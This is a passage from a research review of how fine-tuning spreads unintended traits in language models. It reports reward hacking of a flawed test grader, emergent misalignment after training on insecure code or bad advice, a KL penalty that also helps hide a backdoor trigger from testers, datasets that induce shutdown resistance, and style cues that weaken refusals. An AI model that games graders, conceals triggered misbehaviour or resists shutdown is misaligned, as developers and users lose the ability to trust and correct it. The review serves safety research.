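| Goblins | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Sycophancy | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
| Reward hacking | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

Narrowness was bound to fall somewhat, because the first stage had already made the habit common under every prompt. The second stage's effect under other prompts is more telling, because it depended on the first stage. Alone, the second stage left goblins at 0.4%, but after the first stage it raised them from 46.4% to 68.0%.

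Training different habits in the two stages avoids this complication. When a model learned the goblin habit in the first stage and sycophancy in the second, the narrowness of the sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4. The first stage had also moved the second-stage prompts closer to the default persona. Narrowness fell in every pair of habits, though by varying amounts.

In another experiment, the team moved a prompt towards the default by training a model to continue 8,000 web texts under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as it would have done with no system prompt. The persona distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014, almost to the default. When they then trained the habits under that sentence, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 to −0.1 and that of sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell much less, from 61.9 to 51.3, so narrowness clearly doesn't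 depend on distance alone.

The starting figure of 61.9 makes OpenAI's case harder to explain. When a small model was trained with ordinary SFT under part of the Nerdy prompt, the goblin habit mostly stayed confined to that prompt, whereas in OpenAI's models it spread. This may be because OpenAI's models had already had much more training under other prompts, which the two-stage results suggest can make later habits spread. OpenAI also used RL, reused the outputs and trained with the full, longer Nerdy prompt, any of which could have contributed. No experiment has separated these explanations.

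### Holding the default persona in place

If habits spread by changing the default persona, a developer can try to keep that persona fixed while training under another prompt. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularisation. It adds a KL penalty to the usual SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(s_{\text{train}}) + E_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}}, x)\big)\Big]$$

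The first term teaches the habit under the training prompt. The second penalizes the tuned model for differing from a frozen copy of the original on requests *x* with no added system prompt. Kaplan and colleagues used a similar penalty to protect old facts, but applied it to the training text. Here the two terms use different prompts, so the model can learn the habit under the training prompt without incurring the penalty, as long as it behaves normally when that prompt is absent.

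Zhao and colleagues tested the method under "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt from which habits had spread widely.

| Model and habit | Training prompt, no penalty | Training prompt, penalty | Other prompts, no penalty | Other prompts, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 61.0% | 39.4% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 64.0% | 50.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0% | 74.2% | 69.5% | 10.7% |
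| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 24.5% |

The penalty applied only to the default context, but it also reduced the habits under prompts not used in training, such as one for a journalist and one for an angel. This supports the claim that these contexts share something with the default. But Llama still hacked on about a quarter of tasks under other prompts.

A simpler version needs no change to the loss. The developer samples replies from the original model with no system prompt and mixes them into the training data. This worked about as well, and Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts fell to 4.0%. This version could suit a developer whose tuning service accepts only examples.

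The method can also help hide a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama to give risky financial advice whenever its system message contained a particular code. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 60.7% of the time with the code and 49.3% without it, a rate any tester would notice. With the penalty, it did so 61.3% of the time with the code and 4.6% without it. Keeping a habit in its training context makes it harder for outsiders to find, whether the habit is playful or harmful.

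### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Inoculation prompting takes nearly the opposite approach. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out when people use the model. Two teams developed the method independently and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary SFT, the model showed both traits even on unrelated requests. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the tuned model answered in English once the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but almost never used capitals.

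Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. When told to speak Spanish, the model already gives Spanish words a high probability, so their loss is low. Training then does little to change the model's general preference for English, but it still teaches the model to write in capital letters.

One of their experiments supports this well. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob." Afterwards, that sentence worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention any language. A similar link between "You are Alice." and capital letters had a weaker effect.

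Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain the same results by proposing that training on a reply makes the assistant more like the kind of character who would give that reply to that prompt. An answer in Spanish suggests a Spanish-speaking assistant if nobody asked for Spanish, but only an assistant that follows instructions if the prompt did.

Either account might help explain why the Nerdy prompt did not keep the goblins from spreading to other contexts. The prompt asked for playful language, which made playfulness unsurprising, but it apparently did not ask for creatures. In tests by Tan and colleagues, inoculation worked when the prompt described the unwanted behaviour, but not when a closely matched prompt left it out. Their experiments used SFT, though, so the comparison with OpenAI's RL is tentative.

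Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed training data. One dataset contained only code written to pass a given test case without solving the general problem. With two of the four inoculation prompts, a base model trained on this code solved more problems correctly than it had before training, apparently because it learned to write better-formed code without learning to cheat.

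They also found that prompts can be chosen by testing them before training. The prompts that produced more of the unwanted behaviour in that test usually gave better protection when used during training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The test doesn't work on a model that can't yet follow instructions, because no prompt produces the behaviour.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter a great deal. For the sycophancy task that Zhao and colleagues later reused, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, on a rebuilt version of the task, models trained this way rarely corrected the user's mistake, although a useful model has to give the right answer as well as stop agreeing with the wrong one.

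Training on narrow examples of bad behaviour can lead a model to give harmful replies on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt cut the rate of such replies from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

### A loophole in a coding test

Both 2025 studies used only SFT. Zhao and colleagues compared inoculation with their own penalty in RL, where a model discovers unwanted behaviour by itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a flawed grader. It called `run_tests()` and gave full marks if the function ran without an error, but the model could supply its own version of the function, so an empty test earned as much as a correct solution.

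In RL, the persona-preserving penalty uses replies that the current model writes with no system prompt, and it puts the tuned model first in the divergence:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}}(s_{\text{train}}) + w\,E\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid s_{\text{default}})\big)\Big]$$

This order of terms heavily penalizes outputs that the original model almost never produced, such as a newly discovered trick. The weight *w* was 0.05. The usual KL penalty in RL has the same form but applies under the training prompt.

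The table gives each model's accuracy under a prompt describing an expert programmer, then the share of replies that exploited the loophole under three prompts. All the runs used the programmer prompt for training except inoculation, whose training prompt described the loophole and invited the model to exploit it.

| Training | Accuracy, programmer | Hacking, programmer | Hacking, no system prompt | Hacking, told not to hack |
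|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 49.8% | 41.8% | 53.6% |
| RL with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RL with inoculation | 39.1% | 42.7% | 23.3% | 39.1% |
| RL with the persona-preserving penalty | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

After ordinary RL, the model hacked just as often when the prompt told it not to. Both KL penalties stopped the hacking almost completely. The persona-preserving penalty also kept most of the accuracy gain, while the usual one lost much of it. This difference was only 3.5 points under the programmer prompt, and results varied by a few points between runs, so it is less certain than the fall in hacking. A larger weight *w* also reduced accuracy, so the developer still has to choose it with some care.

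The hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, even though the same kind of penalty had left the habit intact there in SFT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because every SFT example contains the habit, whereas in RL the model has to find the trick before it can earn a reward for it. If the penalty makes the trick rare in all contexts, the model may never find it. This is ideal for preventing cheating, but for a personality such as Nerdy, a developer wants RL to strengthen a style in one context. Nobody has tested whether RL can still do that with the penalty.

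Inoculation did poorly here, and its effect varied a lot between runs. With no system prompt, the hacking rate averaged 23.3% with a standard deviation of 17.4 points, and accuracy was 40.0%, below the untrained model's 43.3%. The inoculation prompt described the exploit, so the model could probably earn reward by cheating from the start, and training would then have done less to reinforce solving the problems. Wichers and colleagues had also seen signs that inoculation weakens over longer training.

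This result comes from one prompt on one small model, and it doesn't rule out that inoculation can work in RL. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic work in which inoculation substantially reduced emergent misalignment in the company's own RL. That is a different measure of success, because a model can keep exploiting a grader without becoming harmful elsewhere.

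### Traits that return with the right prompt

Inoculation may leave the trait in the model and tie it to the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset in which 90 answers to questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, match Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 models trained on it said they were Hitler in 31% of replies when asked their name in the same format as those questions.

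The team then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models for which inoculation had worked. The rate was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", so the trait depended more on the prompt's form than on its meaning. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the 20th century might, worked better, and the trait came back only with very similar wording.

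Training on a model's own outputs reduces the problem in some models. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they used that prompt again in testing, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. Training on its own outputs also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

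Varying the wording of the training prompt does not remove the problem either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a method that marks unwanted behaviour with an invented word and uses that word in several prompts with different wording. Three test prompts without the word still made the trained model more misaligned. Developers who use inoculation should therefore test the model under the normal prompt and under prompts that resemble the training prompt, including ones that forbid the trait.

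A more basic drawback of inoculation is that the developer has to know which trait to ask for. OpenAI did not know that its reward favoured creatures until the goblin habit had spread through several models. With the persona-preserving penalty, the developer doesn't need to know the trait, only to have a copy of the model from before the training. But the penalty preserves whatever that copy does by default, so if the copy already overused goblins, the trained model would too.

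The evidence for the penalty also comes from models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with a fixed system prompt as the context. In practice, earlier turns, an uploaded document or a coding task can set the context too, and Zhao and colleagues did not test whether persona distance predicts anything in those cases.

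## Narrow training data that changed how models respond to harm

Narrow training can change how a model deals with harm. Some models trained on insecure code or bad advice made harmful suggestions in reply to harmless questions. Others became more willing to carry out harmful requests after training on ordinary lists and poems.

### Insecure code and a lesson on security

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* the following year. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with a reply that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the replies did not mention them. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued for wiping out humanity.

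The researchers also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither control produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Since the second control contained the same code as the main dataset, the code alone can't explain the effect. The same reply implies a helpful assistant when the user asked for insecure code, but a deceptive one when the assistant inserts the flaw without warning.

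Dubiński and colleagues, a team that includes Betley, later trained GPT-4.1 on the lesson control data and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. When they added a note about preparing material for a class to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o trained on the lesson data reached only 0.3%. A legitimate reason in the prompt therefore prevented almost all misalignment in GPT-4o, but in GPT-4.1 it left some that the usual questions did not reveal.

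### How often the harmful answers appear

Most studies measure emergent misalignment by asking a model open-ended questions, sampling many answers to each and having a language model score every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense.

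The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study's best-known rate, 20%, came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein built a broader test of 240 unfinished sentences. The model completes each one three times, and another model scores the completions from 0 to 10. They subtract the average score after training on insecure code from the average after training on secure code, which removes any damage that code training does in general. One sentence began with a trusted person's betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed it by describing the end of the friendship after training on secure code, but by describing a threat to the person with a gun after training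 on insecure code.

GPT-4o showed the effect on all six benchmarks they used. Of 12 open models, only two showed it in both of two training runs, and three more showed it in one:

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
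| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B, base version | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Larger models had larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.67, and Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a threshold at around 200 billion parameters. That threshold can apply only to insecure code, because all 12 models they trained on reckless medical advice became significantly more misaligned on the same test. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner and colleagues, 2025), versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a Qwen coding model of the same size trained on insecure code. The coding model also answered incoherently a third of the time, while the advice models almost never did.

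In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a reader objected that these higher rates came from making the training data more like the test. In both, a person asks in plain English what to do and the model answers. On this view, misalignment spreads weakly from code to conversation and strongly only from one topic of advice to another. That seems a fair reading of the rates, but it doesn't fully explain why a model that learned to give bad advice about car maintenance also suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money.

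Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to settle some of these disputes with a larger benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each tuned model, they removed the items on the subject of its training data, so a model trained on insecure code isn't scored on malware. Two judges from different model families scored the answers. For 12 of the 13 training datasets, the team also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no misalignment, so the test prompts alone did not produce the harmful answers. However, the team removed items by subject and not by form, which doesn't fully answer the LessWrong objection. They also trained each model only once on each dataset.

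Their main finding is that models with nearly the same overall rate on Betley's eight questions could differ greatly in which of the eight behaviours had increased.

### Cues from the training data

The original study had already found more misalignment when questions came in a coding format. Dubiński and colleagues found that this dependence can be strong when the insecure code is mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, misaligned answers to plain questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When a system prompt told the models to fill in a template and write their answers as Python strings, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. With only 20% insecure code in the training data, the rates under that prompt were still 22.3% and 31.2%.

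The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, the team trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to three general questions. When the team put the same questions in a maritime setting, such as a fishing trip, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

The ordinary conversations seem to make the model behave badly mainly when the cue is present. Similarly, mixing in the original model's replies largely confined the habits that Zhao and colleagues trained to one system prompt. A few flawed examples in a large, varied dataset may do no visible harm in most conversations but still cause harm when the cue appears, and a standard safety test is unlikely to include that cue.

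### Features for a bad persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that training on code was not essential. They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, and had GPT-4o answer them correctly, with obvious errors or with subtle errors. Training on the wrong answers in any field caused broad misalignment, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

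They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations *h* into a sum of many possible features:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in the current text, and *b* is a constant. The autoencoder learns to keep most of the strengths at zero, so that each piece of text activates only a few features and people can try to interpret them one at a time. The search had four steps:

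1. Measure every feature's average strength on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers.
2. Keep the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that became stronger by the largest amounts.
3. Steer with each one, adding its direction to the original model's activations and subtracting it from the tuned model's.
4. For the features that changed behaviour most, read the texts that activate them most strongly.

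The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, activates on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks in which the user asks a model to play such a character. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other leading features activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

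One proposed explanation is that the model learned many characters from its pretraining text, including villains and cynics. When the training examples contain wrong answers, making one of these characters more likely raises the probability of all those answers at once, which reduces the loss. The character also has opinions about power, money and people, so the model becomes more likely to express those too.

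An RL experiment fits this account. The team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The reward was a single number per answer, far too little information to describe such a persona, so the model presumably had it available already.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

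Steering shows that the features can cause misalignment, but no single feature accounts for all of it. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while models trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. None of the tuned models matched the pattern of behaviour produced by steering with any single feature.

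*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, a post on the Alignment Forum, offers a rival explanation. It suggests that training damaged the insecure-code model's restraint, so that it repeated the sort of thing people write, and did not give it bad intentions. When the ordinary GPT-4o was asked to guess whether answers came from a person or a language model, it judged the insecure-code model's answers far more likely to be human.

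Wang and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this account, in which the training only removes a safety filter. They repeated their experiments on a GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It already gave some harmful answers, scoring 7% on their test, but only in a few narrow areas. After training on wrong advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did. If the training only removed a filter, a model without one should have changed much less. The filter account may still be partly right, because Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened features connected with safety and with being an assistant, as well as strengthening the villainous ones.

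### Reversing the change, or stopping before it

A small amount of good data seemed to undo the damage. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought the rate down to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

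Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how much such recoveries prove. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to realign it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the team matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again. They conclude that length explained most of the rapid recovery, although they also describe realignment soon after the correction. The result is a good reason to match lengths in future tests, but the study covers one model and mainly one dataset, so it is weak grounds for dismissing the recoveries in GPT-4o.

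Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The model then gave misaligned answers to plain questions about 0.1% of the time, and 0.41% of the time with the Python-string prompt. The second rate is very low, but GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers. The remaining cases were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

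Schreiber and Goldstein prefer to prevent the damage by stopping training early. They saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one that was not significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. OpenAI's service did not let them save copies of GPT-4o during training, so they trained it at 3% of the usual learning rate. The model kept 97.7% of the skill, and the gap in alignment shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56.

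In fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, early stopping never prevented misalignment without losing more than a tenth of what the model was supposed to learn. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained one.

A simple curve could explain why broad misalignment appears late. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that the rate of a trained persona outside the training subject often follows from its rate inside it:

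$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{outside}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{inside}})$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given pair of subjects. Suppose *a* is −2 and *b* is 1. When the persona appears in 50% of answers inside the subject, it appears in about 2% outside. When the inside rate is 84%, the outside rate is 16%, and when the inside rate is 98%, the outside rate is about 50%. A test that misses small effects would detect no spread until the end of training, although both rates had been rising throughout. The same study found that low-rank training and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, mostly left the curve unchanged. They reduced the spread largely by reducing what the model learned.

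### Outdated bird names

"Weird Generalization", a later paper from 2025 by Betley and colleagues, used data that looked harmless, unlike insecure code or reckless medical advice. Training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were living in the 19th century. This fits the idea that a model infers who is speaking, since a person who uses those names without comment most likely lived when they were current.

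In the same paper, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. No single answer, such as a liking for Wagner, is alarming. Only the 90 answers had a distinctive format. The tuned model called itself ChatGPT and behaved normally until a question asked for that format, and then it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues later used the 90 answers to test inoculation prompting.

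Researchers had made such datasets by hand, so only a few dozen existed. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). In one of their methods, a language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, then about 150 examples for each. The system trains a small Qwen model on the examples and checks for a chosen behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. It keeps the descriptions that look ordinary and best produce the behaviour, edits them and repeats the process. With this and three other methods, the team collected 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours. Many also produced the chosen behaviour in larger models and other model families.

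Reading the data was a poor way to predict its effects. Machine learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly identified a behaviour that the dataset causes. Guessing would give 50%, and a leading language model was correct in 86% of trials. The datasets were deliberately chosen to favour effects that are hard to predict, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data has side effects. A dataset with a modest effect could also be included, as long as the behaviour became clearly more common than usual.

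At least one released model has had such a side effect. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on material about business skills and about resisting hostile agents. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left this material out of the next version after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new model was somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads), and he thinks the missing training is the likely reason.

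### Lists, poems and refusals

A model can also become less safe without taking on a bad character. Qi and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) found that the style of the harmless data affects which refusals weaken.

The researchers first tested models as released. Many harmful requests in standard safety tests combine a harmful subject with a harmless instruction about form, such as asking for a list. The researchers collected 2,134 of these requests and tested each with and without the instruction about form. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often when it was included. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the instructions that got harmful requests through used wording that was more common in that data.

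To test the cause, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless requests from a public dataset. In one version of the data, every request was for a list, and in another, every request was for a poem. Other versions kept the original mixture of styles or removed the style instructions. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the team discarded any that touched on safety. They trained for two passes through the data, or only about 16 updates of 128 examples each.

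Every version of the training data made the model comply with more harmful requests. The increase was largest when the request used the same style as the training data, so training on poems mainly weakened refusals of requests for harmful poems. Training on lists weakened refusals the most overall, including for requests in other styles, and training on the original mixture weakened them the least. Putting the style instruction at the start or the end of the request made little difference. Replacing half the styled examples with plain ones removed much of the increase.

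Xiao and colleagues think the model learns to treat the style as a sign of a harmless request, because the style appears only with harmless requests in the training data. Warm training data may similarly link friendliness with compliance.

If that is the cause, the remedy is to train the model on some harmful requests in the same style, paired with refusals. The team trained Llama on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles and mixed in just 50 safety examples. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model complied with harmful requests in the training style.

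| Training style | No safety examples | Safety examples in various styles | 50 safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Computer code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Almost any safety examples were enough for lists, but the style clearly had to match for poems and legal documents. Matching examples kept compliance below its starting level in all six styles for a Qwen and a Gemma model. The models learned the styles about as well as without the safety examples. An alternative method, which limits how far training can change the first few tokens of a reply, protected Llama nearly as well in most styles, but Llama learned lists and poems less thoroughly.

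This is one of the easiest precautions for a developer who tunes a model to produce a fixed format. It addresses compliance with harmful requests, but nobody has shown that it prevents emergent misalignment. The two problems seem fairly separate. Rao and colleagues saw no strong effect on compliance when they gave their misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests, although the same models gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

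### Training on good behaviour in one field

If a narrow set of bad examples can make a model broadly worse, a narrow set of good ones might have the opposite effect. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They listed 15 traits, such as honesty, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that put each trait under pressure in 12 fields, including health, law and business. It also wrote criteria for a good reply.

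These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard RL run. The comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone. On 53 tests that the team had not built for this purpose, the model trained with the conversations scored an average of 9.1 points higher, and it did better on 44 of them. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

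In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score on a general test of misalignment rose from 0.840 to 0.877, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

The reward mattered more than the conversations. Scores improved significantly on seven of the ten tests the team checked with the original reward, but on none when the team kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead.

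Part of the improvement came from more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests. Refusals don't explain most of the gain, since the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the team counted only the prompts that both it and the comparison model had answered. It did at least as well as the comparison model in maths, science and coding.

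Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the training with prompts. Prompting for poor medical guidance lowered the comparison model's average score on health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the score of the model trained on the new data only from 0.455 to 0.336. Prompting for careful guidance helped both models about equally, so the model trained on the new data still responded to prompts.

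The team then fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. Its medical answers became much worse, but its score on the general misalignment test fell by only 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through the RL stage. This is the weakest of the comparisons, because the other model lacked the standard RL as well as the new data. A long run of ordinary RL might make a model just as hard to misalign, but the team did not test this.

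## Loss of earlier abilities: what predicts it and whether it lasts

Fine-tuning often lowers scores on tasks it did not target. For example, InstructGPT's results on public benchmarks fell during RL, and the warm version of Llama-8B lost almost nine points on MMLU. Developers want to predict and limit such losses. They also want to know whether a model that fails a test has lost the ability or only stopped using it, because an unused ability is much easier to restore.

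### RL and SFT at equal gains

Comparisons of forgetting have to hold the new learning constant, because a model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with RL and dozens with SFT under many settings, then compared the ones that did equally well on the new task. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and three new tasks: maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The RL runs used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no KL penalty. The SFT runs in maths and chemistry used worked answers written by stronger models. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval.

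RL left the six scores for earlier abilities nearly unchanged while accuracy on the new task rose. SFT could reach similar accuracy, but it lowered those scores. The loss was sharpest in maths, where even a small gain in accuracy came with a large drop in the scores. In repeat SFT runs on chemistry with 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, the starting scores were higher but the trade-off was the same.

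In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for two of those models, in percentage points. Gains are on the trained task, and losses are averages over the other tasks, which included two safety tests. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
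|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Instructions (IFEval) | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

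SFT improved instruction following more than RL did in both models, and improved MMLU slightly more in Qwen, but RL produced larger gains in the other three cases. SFT on the arithmetic puzzles also damaged Llama's ordinary conversation. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, whereas after RL on the same puzzles it was 42.0%. The model had probably stopped replying in a usable form, since two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have removed everything it knew.

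SFT does not always do worse than RL. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports one SFT model that beat the RL models on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark outside its training. That model was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen trained on answers from a larger Qwen. Training a Gemma model on the same answers caused much broader forgetting. Training examples seem to do less harm when they resemble what the model would have written itself.

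### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and his co-authors looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best one they found was the KL divergence between the original and the tuned model, averaged over prompts *x* from the new task:

$$E_{x \sim \text{new task}}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

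The divergence takes the original model first, the reverse of the usual order in the RL penalty. It is therefore largest when the tuned model has almost stopped producing something the original often produced.

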